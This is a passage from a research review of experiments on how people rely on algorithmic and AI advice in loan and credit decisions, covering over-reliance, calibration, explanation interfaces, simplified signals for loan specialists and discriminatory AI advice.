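At the end, participants rated the algorithm's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions on five-point scales. More confident participants were no more accurate in any of the five groups that saw the algorithm's estimate. In two of them, the group with pre-filled answers and the group that answered first, more confident participants did worse. Participants in those two groups also tended to rate the algorithm as more accurate when it had performed worse on their loans.

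The participants' failure to rate the model's performance correctly is weak evidence of whether people can tell a good credit model from a bad one. Everyone worked with the same model, and its performance varied only because each participant saw a different set of 40 loans. To rate it correctly, they had to notice whether it had been lucky or unlucky on their set, which is hard.

Green and Chen also measured the algorithm's influence on each answer with a version of the weight of advice. For most groups, this measure started from the average answer for that loan among people who never saw the algorithm. For participants who answered once before seeing the algorithm's prediction, it started from their own initial estimate. The researchers then checked whether the algorithm had more influence on the loans where it scored better. Only participants who received explanations showed this pattern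 with loans. The explanations did not significantly raise these participants' scores, and other experimenters have studied that puzzle in more detail.

Even a sensible participant might have failed this check. Suppose the algorithm gives two similar borrowers a 30% risk of default, and one of them defaults. Its estimate scores 0.51 for the borrower who defaulted and 0.91 for the other. Nobody who has only the same seven facts can know in advance which estimate to distrust. In Fok and Weld's terms, Green and Chen graded reliance by its outcome.

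Their experiment therefore measured people's general willingness to follow an algorithm. It did not count how often people followed wrong advice, which would be hard with this task because an estimate of 30% can't simply be marked right or wrong.

### Fairness in the pretrial experiment

LendingClub's data did not include race, gender or age, so Green and Chen could not test whether participants treated groups of borrowers differently. They tested this only in a parallel experiment on pretrial release, in which 1,156 participants estimated the risk that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. The profiles gave each defendant's race and gender, which the model did not use.

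When the algorithm's estimate was higher than the one unaided participants gave, it raised people's estimates more for black defendants than for white defendants. Among participants who simply saw the algorithm's estimate, its influence averaged 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap was 0.07 among those who gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's. That group was again the most accurate of the participants, with a score of 0.782, compared with 0.750 for unaided participants and 0.803 for the algorithm.

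*Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a short summary by Green and Chen (2020), states that this kind of bias appeared in all settings, but the full paper reports the test only for defendants. A reviewer might well treat a high risk score as more believable for some loan applicants than for others, but the loan experiment provides no evidence on this.

### An AI that makes different mistakes for different groups

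Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, came closer to testing reliance on wrong advice. In their experiment, 63 business undergraduates at a US university approved or rejected loans with help from an AI whose errors the researchers controlled.

Each student judged 100 LendingClub loans, half of which had performed badly, in ten rounds of ten. In every round they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendations, made final decisions and then learned how all ten loans had turned out. They had two minutes per round for the initial decisions, or about 12 seconds per loan.

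The researchers split the applicants at random into two invented groups, Purple and Orange, so that students would bring no existing prejudice to the task. For 35 students, the AI wrongly rejected 60% of good Purple applicants and 20% of good Orange ones. It also wrongly approved 60% of bad Orange applicants and 20% of bad Purple ones. For the other 28 students, all four error rates were 20%.

| | AI with unequal errors | Students using it | AI with equal errors | Students using it |
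|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good loans rejected | 40% | 28% | 20% | 27% |
| Bad loans approved | 40% | 33% | 20% | 24% |

On average, students made fewer errors than the poor AI but more than the good one. They rejected nearly the same share of good loans with either AI, which suggests that they often relied on their own judgement. This helped them avoid some of the poor AI's errors, but they also missed some of the benefit of the good AI's advice.

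Some of the AI's bias still affected the students' decisions. The difference between Purple and Orange in the share of good loans rejected was 8 percentage points larger for students with the biased AI. The difference between Orange and Purple in the share of bad loans approved was about 10 points larger. The AI's own gaps were 40 points, so between a fifth and a quarter of its bias carried over into the students' decisions. This is indirect evidence that students relied on wrong advice. Luong and colleagues recorded decisions before and after the advice, so they could have counted over-reliance directly, but they did not report a count.

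The biased AI was also less accurate overall, at 60% compared with 80%. Students using it made about $6,000 less per round for the imaginary lender, and its lower accuracy alone could explain that difference. The analysis treats the 630 rounds as independent observations, although they came from only 63 people, so the results may look more certain than they are.

Luong and colleagues put more weight on how the results changed over time. In the last five rounds, students with the biased AI made on average $4,546 more per round than that AI would have made alone. Students with the unbiased AI still made $2,395 less per round than it would have made alone. The researchers conclude that people can learn to correct a biased algorithm if they work with it repeatedly and get timely feedback.

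The students may have learned something simpler. They earned 20 cents for a correct decision, lost 40 cents for approving a bad loan and got nothing for rejecting a good one. If *q* is the chance that a loan is good, approving pays more than rejecting when

0.20q − 0.40(1 − q) > 0.20(1 − q)

or when *q* is above 75%. Only 60% of the loans that the biased AI approved were good. A student who followed it throughout would have made $4 in bonuses, while one who rejected all 100 loans would have made $10. Students could therefore do better than this AI by distrusting its approvals, without ever noticing how it treated the two colours. Their ratings point in this direction too, since those with the biased AI trusted it less but did not rate it as significantly less fair. It also appears that everyone saw the same loans in the same rounds, so the later loans may just have been easier for people.

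Real analysts would find it much harder to learn this way, because these students saw within minutes how every loan had ended, including the ones they rejected.

### Changing the probability that people see

People may also respond badly to an algorithm because they misread its numbers. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes, so that about 80% of the borrowers it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-calibrated probabilities change people's decisions.

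They asked 175 crowd workers to act as bank loan officers and gave each of them 20 loans from a public dataset. Participants rated how likely they were to approve a loan from 1 to 5, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment and could revise their rating. They then learned the real outcome and rated their trust in the model. The researchers divided them equally among five versions of the estimate:

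- the raw output of a neural network
- the same output after calibration
- the calibrated output with a further adjustment for how people perceive probabilities
- the raw output with that adjustment
- adjusted probabilities paired with random outcomes, so that the predictions were useless.

The adjustment comes from prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices. It holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, according to the function

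w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where *p* is the stated probability, *w(p)* is the weight a person gives it, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri and colleagues used a value of 0.71, which earlier researchers had estimated for Americans. At that value, a person treats a stated 90% as if it were about 79%. To make her act on a true chance of 79%, the screen would have to display about 90%. This is a remedy for the misreading that Xu and Dean imagined in their hypothetical loan manager.

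Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's approval ratings followed the model's estimates. The adjusted and calibrated version produced a significantly higher correlation than every other version except the adjusted raw output. Participants reported similar trust in all versions except the useless predictions, which they trusted least. People can apparently notice when a model is worthless, although Green and Chen's participants could not detect small chance differences in one model's accuracy.

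Calibration's small effect here isn't surprising. The raw model's probabilities were off by only about six percentage points on average, and calibration barely changed how often the model was right. The bonus also gave participants little reason to care about precise probabilities. Correct approvals and correct rejections earned the same amount, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, so approving made sense whenever repayment was more likely than default. By contrast, a bank that needs about an 86% chance of repayment to break even would expect to lose money on a loan with an 80% chance and make money on one with a 90% chance.

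Nizri and colleagues measured general willingness to follow the model. They call the higher correlation an improvement in decision-making, but a person who follows a model more closely also follows its mistakes more closely. The display was designed for someone who discounts high numbers. If it showed 90% for borrowers who repay 79% of the time, it would mislead an analyst who knew her bank's break-even point, and she might approve loans that lose money.

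### What people say about algorithms

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) of the University of Toronto studied attitudes by changing only the stated source of repayment predictions. They showed 179 crowd workers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. Half read that the predictions came from a "credit analyst" and half that they came from a "statistical model".

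Four of the ten predictions were wrong, and in all four the assessor judged someone who had repaid to be a bad risk. These errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version but only women in the biased version, where the assessor predicted that every woman would fail to repay. Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, saw the true outcome, then rated how fair and understandable the prediction was and said whether they would trust the assessor in real life.

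In the final questions, participants rated the model lower than the analyst, by 0.27 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.33 for fairness, 0.41 for how well people understood it and 0.53 for whether their own bank should use it. Before participants saw any errors, they rated the two about equally, and the difference appeared after the first error.

Ratings of the model dropped significantly further than ratings of the analyst on every question when the errors fell only on women, but the drops did not differ significantly when the errors fell on both sexes. Only about 45 participants saw each combination of label and bias, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Written comments showed a similar pattern, with 11 people praising the analyst and two praising the model. Two participants who had seen the biased analyst called the predictions fair.

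Mok and colleagues found good evidence of algorithm aversion in participants' stated attitudes. The participants made no lending decisions, so the study could not measure over-reliance on the assessor. A loan officer might dislike a model and still follow it because her manager expects her to.

*Consumer Finance and AI* (Packin, 2020) reports a survey experiment on consumer finance, including significant investment decisions. The American participants preferred recommendations from algorithms to those from human experts, even after the algorithm had performed poorly or made mistakes. Packin links this preference to a lower likelihood of seeking a second opinion.

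The two results are easier to reconcile because the studies asked different questions. Packin's respondents chose whose advice to take about their own money, while the Toronto participants judged how someone else had assessed a stranger. Packin also cites polling in which the public trusts bankers far less than nurses or doctors, so some respondents may have preferred the algorithm mainly because they did not want advice from a banker.

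Packin also describes experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had seen an algorithm's forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it had beaten their own forecasts. In those experiments, the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgement. Someone who prefers her own judgement to an algorithm could, without contradiction, still prefer the algorithm to a financial adviser.

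Packin calls the preference automation bias, but a person's stated choice of adviser does not show whether she would check the advice.

### Crowd workers and loan officers

Crowd workers who read a few facts for a few cents may tell us little about loan officers. The stakes in these experiments were small. In Green and Chen's experiment, someone who improved from the average unaided score to the average of the best group would have earned about 11 cents more over 40 loans. The average bonus in the calibration experiment was 31 cents. Luong's students earned about $10 in total, but they had to work very quickly. People with so little to gain may copy an algorithm to save effort, or ignore it because a mistake costs almost nothing, so it is hard to say which way low stakes distort the results.

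A more serious problem is that the participants had no information beyond what the model used. Green and Chen's experiment shows that lay people add little to a model under those conditions, but it doesn't show how well a loan officer would use information that the model lacks.

Lay people may also gain more from an algorithm than professionals would. Unaided participants did worse than they would have by guessing 30% for every loan, whereas anyone who has worked in lending for a year should have a fair idea of how often loans default. If the algorithm mainly corrected participants' misjudgment of the default rate, it would help an experienced analyst much less.

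The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. People who answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate had the same stakes and the same seven facts as those who saw it at once, so neither can explain why they did better. Loan officers might still respond differently to when they see the estimate. Green and Chen warn against assuming that professionals behave like their participants. They point out that judges are prone to many of the same errors of thinking as other people, but whether this is true of loan officers would need testing in a bank.

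One reply to the objection is that many of the people who funded peer-to-peer loans were also lay people. Their task was much closer to these experiments than to a loan officer's job, and like the participants, they had little experience and little information about each borrower.

The participants' task still differed from an investor's. Investors risked their own money and could skip any loan they found confusing. They also had to weigh risk against interest, since a loan with a 20% chance of default may be worth making only if the rate is high enough, whereas Green and Chen paid participants only for accurate estimates of risk. Other researchers have recruited bank customers who have invested in loans, who are a closer match. The comparison with investors also doesn't justify the experiments in which participants played loan officers, because a bank employee has training, colleagues and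 a supervisor who will ask about defaults.

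## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch bad loan advice

A common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to show people the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. In the earlier example of the merged credit file, an analyst who sees only "reject" may never look at the papers showing that the default belongs to someone else with the same name. If she also sees that the recommendation is based on the default, she knows to check whose it is.

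Explanations may persuade people whether or not the advice is right. Jakubik and colleagues cite the hypothesis that people take explanations as a general sign of competence and stop examining each recommendation. They also cite an experiment on spotting deception, in which participants followed an AI's advice more often when it came with explanations, even ones with random content.

Green and Chen's loan experiment could not show whether explanations help people catch bad advice, because its participants only estimated risk. Later researchers asked for yes-or-no decisions and deliberately included wrong recommendations, so they could count how often people followed bad advice.

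### Types of explanation

These invented examples all concern an applicant whom a model recommends rejecting:

| Type | What the analyst might see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Two missed payments raised the estimated risk more than any other fact. |
| Predicted profit or loss | Lending has an expected loss of €310, and refusing has none. |
| Counterfactual | The model would recommend approval for €7,000 instead of €10,000. |
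| Similar cases | The model also rejected the three most similar earlier applicants. |
| Rule | The model nearly always rejects people with no credit history and an income below €1,500. |
| Dialogue with an assistant | The analyst types "Would a longer time in her job help?" and gets an answer. |
| Expert domain knowledge | Experienced lenders are wary of a high income that the applicant can't document. |

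Feature importance comes in two forms. Global importance describes how much the model uses each fact across all loans, so it looks the same for every applicant. Local importance describes one applicant. SHAP, a common local method, splits a prediction into contributions from each fact:

estimated risk = average estimated risk + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each φ is the average change in the prediction from adding that fact to different combinations of the other facts. If the average risk is 12%, missed payments might add 9 percentage points, existing debts might add 4, and a long employment history might subtract 3, for a total of 22%. An analyst who knows that the missed payments belong to someone else can see roughly how much of the score depends on them.

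A counterfactual usually describes the smallest change to the application that would reverse the model's recommendation. It can expose a strange pattern. If the model would approve a rejected applicant had their income been lower, for example, something is probably wrong.

Most of these explanations come from the model. If the model has learned a false pattern, an accurate explanation describes that pattern, and the analyst has to recognise it as false. Expert domain knowledge comes from outside the model, so it can contradict the recommendation.

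### Predicted profits and feature importance

Jakubik and colleagues recruited 121 lay people online for a pilot. Each participant decided whether to lend to each of 12 LendingClub applicants, based on six facts such as income, credit score and interest rate. The AI gave wrong advice on four applicants, twice recommending a loan and twice a refusal. Participants earned four cents for each correct decision.

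The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw only the recommendation, the second also saw the predicted financial outcome of lending and of refusing, and the third saw the recommendation with a feature-importance chart.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommendation only | 79.8% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
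| Recommendation and predicted outcomes | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |
| Recommendation and feature importance | 81.6% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

The figures of 79.8% and 81.6% follow from the other two columns.

Seeing predicted outcomes raised participants' over-reliance by 8.9 percentage points but barely changed their accuracy, because they also followed right advice 4 points more often. That gain amounts to about 0.32 more correct decisions per person over the eight loans with right advice, while the extra over-reliance amounts to about 0.36 fewer over the four loans with wrong advice.

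The gain and the loss would not cancel out for a more accurate AI. The AI in this pilot was right on 85% of loans overall, but the researchers chose a sample in which it was right on only two thirds. If people reacted the same way to a typical mix of loans, showing them predicted outcomes would raise their accuracy by about 2 points (0.85 × 4.0 − 0.15 × 8.9).

Most of the extra reliance occurred when participants saw a predicted loss. They followed 80.6% of those recommendations, compared with 70.7% for people who saw only the recommendation and 68.4% for those who saw feature importance. Predicted gains made little difference. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this from prospect theory, which holds that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If loan officers reacted the same way, the display would mainly add false rejections, which lenders rarely discover.

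None of these differences between groups was statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, the over-reliance result is compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of nearly 20 points. The pilot gives firmer evidence that people had some ability to tell good advice from bad, because every group followed right advice significantly more often than wrong advice, even without an explanation.

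Neither explanation helped participants much in finding errors. The feature-importance chart was global, so it could not show what was unusual about any one applicant. The AI recommended whichever option had the better predicted outcome, so the predicted outcomes always supported its advice, including the four times it was wrong. At best, a small gap between the two predictions might have alerted participants to a close case.

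Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested explanations specific to each applicant. Their 288 participants judged eight loan requests after practicing on eight others. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's advice without an explanation, and four saw the advice with one type of explanation each (feature importance, similar cases, a rule or counterfactuals). The advice was wrong on three of the eight requests.

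Counterfactual explanations improved participants' accuracy, while local feature importance did not, although participants found counterfactuals harder to understand. Accuracy improved because people followed the AI more when it was right. Counterfactuals therefore usefully reduced under-reliance, but this is not evidence that they helped anyone catch bad advice.

All the groups with AI also saw its confidence in each prediction, and they followed its advice significantly more often when that confidence was high. Confidence was a poor guide in this experiment because the researchers had balanced the cases so that two of the four high-confidence recommendations were wrong, compared with one of the four low-confidence ones. A loan officer with a well-calibrated model would have better reason to rely on its confidence.

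### Explanations through a dashboard or a conversation

People may get more from explanations if they can ask for the ones they need. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this idea with 306 participants, as reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Participants read 11 facts about each of ten loan applicants, decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

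The control group saw the advice without an explanation. Another group had a dashboard with five tools:

- the general effect of one fact on predictions
- the SHAP contributions for the current applicant
- the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- a form for changing the applicant's details and getting a new prediction
- the path through a decision tree that led to the advice.

Three groups got the same explanations through a conversation. In the simplest version, participants chose questions from menus. The second version also referred to the three facts each participant had named as most important to their first decision, so that they would compare their reasoning with the model's. In the third, participants typed questions to an assistant running on GPT-4, a language model that newer ones now outperform.

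All participants first decided without help, so He and colleagues could calculate how often people corrected their mistakes after receiving correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often they resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

| Interface | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final agreement with AI | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 74% | 62% |
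| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 86% | 65% |
| Conversation with menus | 60% | 23% | 89% | 67% |
| Conversation about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 89% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right decision for wrong advice. People with explanations also corrected more of their own errors on average, but only the menu-based conversation group differed significantly from the control group, and the evidence for that difference was weaker. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group was less accurate on average than the AI alone. Explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more, and did little to help them choose when to agree.

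Each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, and the ratios exclude cases where the first decision already matched the advice, so one person's ratio may be based on a single loan. The group averages are more informative, and they show that self-reliance fell substantially in all four groups with explanations.

The GPT-4 group kept the fewest correct decisions, significantly fewer than the dashboard group. Fluent answers may make weak reasons sound better. But He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistration, the plan they published before collecting data, so the comparison needs to be repeated. A newer assistant might explain the model more accurately, which could reduce over-reliance, or argue for its advice more persuasively, which could increase it.

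Similarly, in hiring, *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made participants stick more closely to inaccurate ratings of job applicants.

### Understanding the model and trusting it

He and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In questionnaires, participants rated how well they understood the system and the facts it used, and how much they had learned across the tasks. The researchers also compared the three facts that each participant named as most important with the model's own SHAP ranking. Participants scored higher if they named facts that mattered a lot to the model, and higher still if they put the most important one first. In its usual form, this score is

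score = [r₁ + r₂ / log₂(3) + r₃ / 2] / highest possible value

where *r* is 11 for the model's most important fact, 10 for the next and so on down to 1. Someone who named the model's first, fourth and ninth most important facts would score about 0.80.

He and colleagues found no significant difference in self-reported understanding between the dashboard group and the two conversation groups in their planned comparison. This does not support the claim in their abstract that conversation can bring about better understanding than a dashboard. On the objective score, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations, even though it spent the longest on the study, at 62 minutes on average.

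The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. In an exploratory analysis, participants who reported better understanding and higher trust also tended to over-rely on the AI more. This fits the theory, but a general tendency to trust automation could also explain it, because people with that tendency reported better understanding on every questionnaire measure and followed the AI more.

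Even a participant who understands the model may not catch its errors. She may know that it gives great weight to credit history but not know whether that is a mistake for the applicant she is assessing.

Reported trust is also a poor measure of reliance. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) used a loan-approval game and found that average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. Only 15 people took part, and Sunny doesn't report whether they followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Participants used both a good AI and a deliberately flawed one, so higher trust would have been a mistake in some cases.

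### Adding knowledge from outside the model

In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), Dikmen and Burns had non-experts choose investments on a simulated peer-to-peer lending platform with an AI assistant. Some participants could also question the AI using domain knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified.

Participants with this knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, which is what advocates of explanations hope for. They also reported less trust in it. However, their overall investment performance did not change.

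One possible reason is that people who became more sceptical also ignored some good advice, and so lost the benefit. Investment returns also depend partly on luck, which can hide a small improvement in judgement.

Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. It had 60 participants in three conditions: domain knowledge on a separate display, domain knowledge built into the assistant, and no domain knowledge. Like the article, the thesis reports that domain knowledge reduced reliance on wrong advice, but it also reports better task performance. The two may use different measures of performance. Until someone repeats the experiment, the drop in over-reliance is the more dependable finding, and any effect on returns remains doubtful.

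### Errors in the data and errors in the reasoning

A person may need a different explanation to find a mistyped income than to find a badly designed rule. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this with 8,860 UK adults in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Participants imagined that they had applied for credit, read a profile that they were to treat as correct, and decided whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision in five cases.

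Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its reasoning was flawed, for instance by ignoring a relevant fact. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, and another named only the facts that mattered to the decision. A third combined elements of both, and the last added the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

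The full list of data worked best on average. It helped people challenge flawed reasoning but made them worse at spotting incorrect data. Belton and colleagues suggest that a wrong entry is harder to notice in a longer list. They also suggest that people who see the algorithm's reasoning may check whether it followed its own rule and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. Participants who saw more of how the algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions but judged them less well on average.

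This experiment was far larger than the others, but every participant got some explanation, so it can't show whether explanations are better than no explanation. Applicants also know their own income and debts, whereas a loan officer has to check whether the file is correct, so the same explanation might help an applicant complain but do little for the officer who handles the complaint.

### Why the experiments give different results

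Showing feature importance left over-reliance almost unchanged in the pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, but the interfaces in the later experiment by He and colleagues increased it sharply. The share of wrong advice is unlikely to explain the difference, because it was 33% in the pilot and 30% in the later experiment.

The order of decisions is a more plausible reason. Participants in He and colleagues' study had to give an answer before they saw the AI's advice. People may cling to a first answer, so an explanation could change many minds. In the pilot, participants saw the recommendation at once, so some may have adopted it before they considered the explanation.

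In both experiments, people without explanations ended up agreeing with the AI in about 74% of cases. With explanations, agreement rose only to about 75% for the pilot's feature-importance chart and 80% for its predicted outcomes, but to between 85% and 89% for He and colleagues' interfaces. The amount of explanation may matter more than the order. People in the pilot saw one simple display and typically finished the study in ten minutes. He and colleagues' groups with explanations had much more exposure to a single model's reasons. They spent between 34 and 62 minutes on average, and those in the conversations had to view at least two types of explanation each time.

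Unlike Jakubik and colleagues, He and colleagues counted over-reliance only among people whose first decision was right, so a display that changes minds has a larger effect on their measure.

Feedback may also have played a part. In the pilot, participants learned the right answer for three practice loans, including one with wrong advice, so they had seen that the AI could fail. They got no feedback on the 12 test loans. He and colleagues describe a practice example but no feedback on their ten loans. Without feedback, people cannot learn which reasons tend to accompany bad advice. Luong's students improved against a biased AI when they saw the results of every round, but Green and Chen's participants made worse estimates with feedback. Neither Jakubik's team nor He's varied feedback, so its effect on how people use explanations is a guess.

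Participants can catch an error only if the information they see reveals it. Belton and colleagues built errors into their cases that participants could detect from the information provided. He and colleagues, and Cau and Spano, used a public dataset in which the "right" answer is whether a lender had accepted the request, not whether the borrower repaid, so a participant who disagreed with that record might have made a good loan. Jakubik and colleagues used a model's estimate of the better decision as the right answer, which participants had no independent way to check.

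The loan approval experiments with lay participants therefore offer little evidence about an analyst who has a document that contradicts the algorithm's reason, such as one showing that a default belongs to someone else with the applicant's name. Dikmen and Burns came closer to this situation by giving participants outside knowledge. Trials with working loan evaluators can test explanations on staff who already have such knowledge.

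## Experiments with lending professionals on constructed cases

Experiments on students and crowd workers can't show whether years in lending help people use an algorithm's advice well. Three research teams have tested professionals instead. They used constructed cases, which are short files prepared for an experiment, so no real loan depended on the answers.

### A probability or a yes-or-no signal

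Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited about 150 US loan officers, underwriters and processors, whom they call loan specialists. All had at least a year's experience, with an average of 12 years. Most came through job postings on LinkedIn and Indeed. About a quarter came through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and the main results hold without them.

Each specialist made 60 decisions on simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. For each one, they first estimated the chance that the applicant would pay on time, then approved or denied the loan. They earned ten cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or denied one that the borrower had not.

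The researchers trained an AI on Home Credit's repayment records and compared five conditions:

- the application alone
- the application and the AI's estimated chance of repayment
- the application and whether that estimate was above 30%
- the application and whether it was above 50%
- the application and whether it was above 70%.

Specialists did best with the 50% signal. They were 4 percentage points more accurate with it than with the probability and 6 points more accurate than with no AI, which implies that the probability added only about 2 points. They also did better with the 50% signal than with the signals at 30% and 70%, so simplicity alone can't explain the advantage. They decided about 7% faster with the 50% signal than with the probability.

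Dreyfuss and Hoong compare these results with a rational decision-maker who combines the file and the AI's estimate correctly. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists who saw the probability and this benchmark, so the full gap was about 10 points and specialists with the best signal were still about 6 points short. In this experiment, the rational decision-maker would have followed the 50% signal every time, so the remaining shortfall came from specialists who overrode it.

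### How less information can lead to better decisions

A yes-or-no signal doesn't show whether the AI's estimate is 51% or 99%. Losing that detail can help someone who combines evidence badly, for instance by counting the same facts twice, but it can't help someone who combines evidence perfectly.

Suppose a loan officer reads an application and estimates a 30% chance of repayment. The AI, which has used everything in the file, estimates 60%. Her reading adds nothing to what the AI used, so the best estimate is 60%. Correct approvals and correct denials earn the same bonus, so she should approve any applicant whose chance of repayment is above 50%. But she treats her reading as separate evidence, averages the two figures, gets 45% and denies the loan.

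Now suppose she sees only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and knows that applicants above 50% repay 80% of the time on average. She averages 30% and 80%, gets 55% and approves. Her decision changed because the signal grouped a borderline applicant with stronger ones.

It can also mislead her. The table is based on the assumptions that she always averages the two figures and that, on average, 20% of applicants below the line repay.

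| Officer's estimate | AI's estimate | Best decision | If she sees the AI's estimate | If she sees only yes or no |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | Approve | 45%: deny | 55%: approve |
| 65% | 40% | Deny | 52.5%: approve | 42.5%: deny |
| 10% | 95% | Approve | 52.5%: approve | 45%: deny |

The signal corrects her first two decisions but makes the third one wrong, because she no longer sees the very high estimate that would have overcome her doubts. The signal helps overall if mild disagreements are more common than extreme ones. That seems likely when the officer and the AI work from the same facts, since their estimates will rarely be as far apart as 10% and 95%.

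The position of the line matters too. A line at 70% would put the applicant with a 60% chance among the "no" cases and push the officer to deny her. A line at 30% would put the applicant with a 40% chance among the "yes" cases. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best line is approximately where someone who knew only the AI's estimate would switch from denial to approval. With equal bonuses, that is 50%. For the lender in the earlier examples, it would be the break-even chance of about 86%.

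Their result can also apply when an officer knows something the AI does not, but only if moving the line slightly has little effect on which officers follow the signal and if the cases in which they follow it resemble the rest.

The experiment did not test that situation. A specialist's own reading of the file did not help predict repayment once the AI's estimate was taken into account, so any display that made specialists follow the AI more closely around the 50% line would have raised their expected accuracy. A real officer may have a document that the AI cannot read, and to weigh it properly she needs to know whether the case was close, which the 50% signal hides. The experiment is good evidence that a simpler display can reduce under-reliance, but it provides little evidence about over-reliance.

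The benefit may not extend to other tasks either. Dreyfuss and Hoong discuss a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which online participants checked facts with an AI's help, and simplified signals were no better than the full estimate. The two studies differed in both task and participants, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

US mortgage lenders already work with simplified signals. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, supply software that sorts applications into categories such as "approve" and "refer". Lenders use these categories as advice and remain responsible for checking the borrower's documents.

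### Which specialists gained most

Specialists with less experience made worse decisions without AI but improved more with it. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that these specialists were more open to advice because they had fewer effective rules of thumb. This supports the earlier suspicion that results from lay people overstate how much an algorithm would help an experienced analyst.

A separate test measured automation neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to information from an algorithm. A common way to model it is

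new odds = old odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^α

where the odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. A value of 1 for α is correct, a lower value means neglect and a higher value means that the person gives the AI too much weight. Suppose an officer thinks repayment and default equally likely, so her odds are 1. If the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 4, her estimate should rise to 80%. With an α of 0.5, she multiplies them by only 2 and arrives at 67%. Specialists who showed automation neglect on the test made less effective use of the AI in their loan decisions.

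Specialists who thought they had little insight to add to the AI's were less accurate without it. They also responded more to its advice, especially when the advice was a yes or no.

Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but with it, men's accuracy improved nearly four times as much as women's. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to men being more willing to rely on AI advice. The ratio is a rough estimate because the final sample had only 149 people, 87 of them women.

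These differences suggest that the display could be tailored to each person. From the specialists' past decisions, the researchers estimated that about 45% of them would do better with a line other than 50%, and that tailoring the signal would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points. These predictions come from a statistical model and still need to be tested in a separate trial.

More than half of the specialists chose a yes-or-no signal or no AI over the full probability when their choice affected what they would see and earn. Those who chose the signal were willing to give up over a third of their bonus per case to get it.

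### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. Their report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, covers 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 in banking and 706 in human resources. About 42% of the bankers had more than five years' experience.

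The loans came from a simple game. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants and asked what they would do if a banker lent them 100 points, worth €4.30. The money would grow to 300 points, and the applicant could return any amount from 0 to 300. On average, applicants returned 108. Bad borrowers in this experiment chose to keep the money, whereas many real borrowers default because they have lost a job or fallen ill.

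Each banker then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person in each pair to lend to. The profiles gave gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Each banker received the amount that one of their chosen applicants had returned. In a parallel task, the human-resources staff hired people to add up numbers and earned more if those people got more sums right.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One had no AI. Another had a "generic" AI that used applicants' gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans. The third had a "fair" AI that used neither. Both AIs graded each applicant with plus and minus signs, and the researchers told participants who had an AI whether it could lead them to discriminate.

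### Results for bankers and for human-resources staff

The AI's advice did not improve the choices of either profession. The table compares the applicants that participants chose with those they would have chosen by following the AI.

| | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bankers: average points returned | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Bankers, had they followed the AI | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
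| Human-resources staff: average correct sums | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Human-resources staff, had they followed the AI | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

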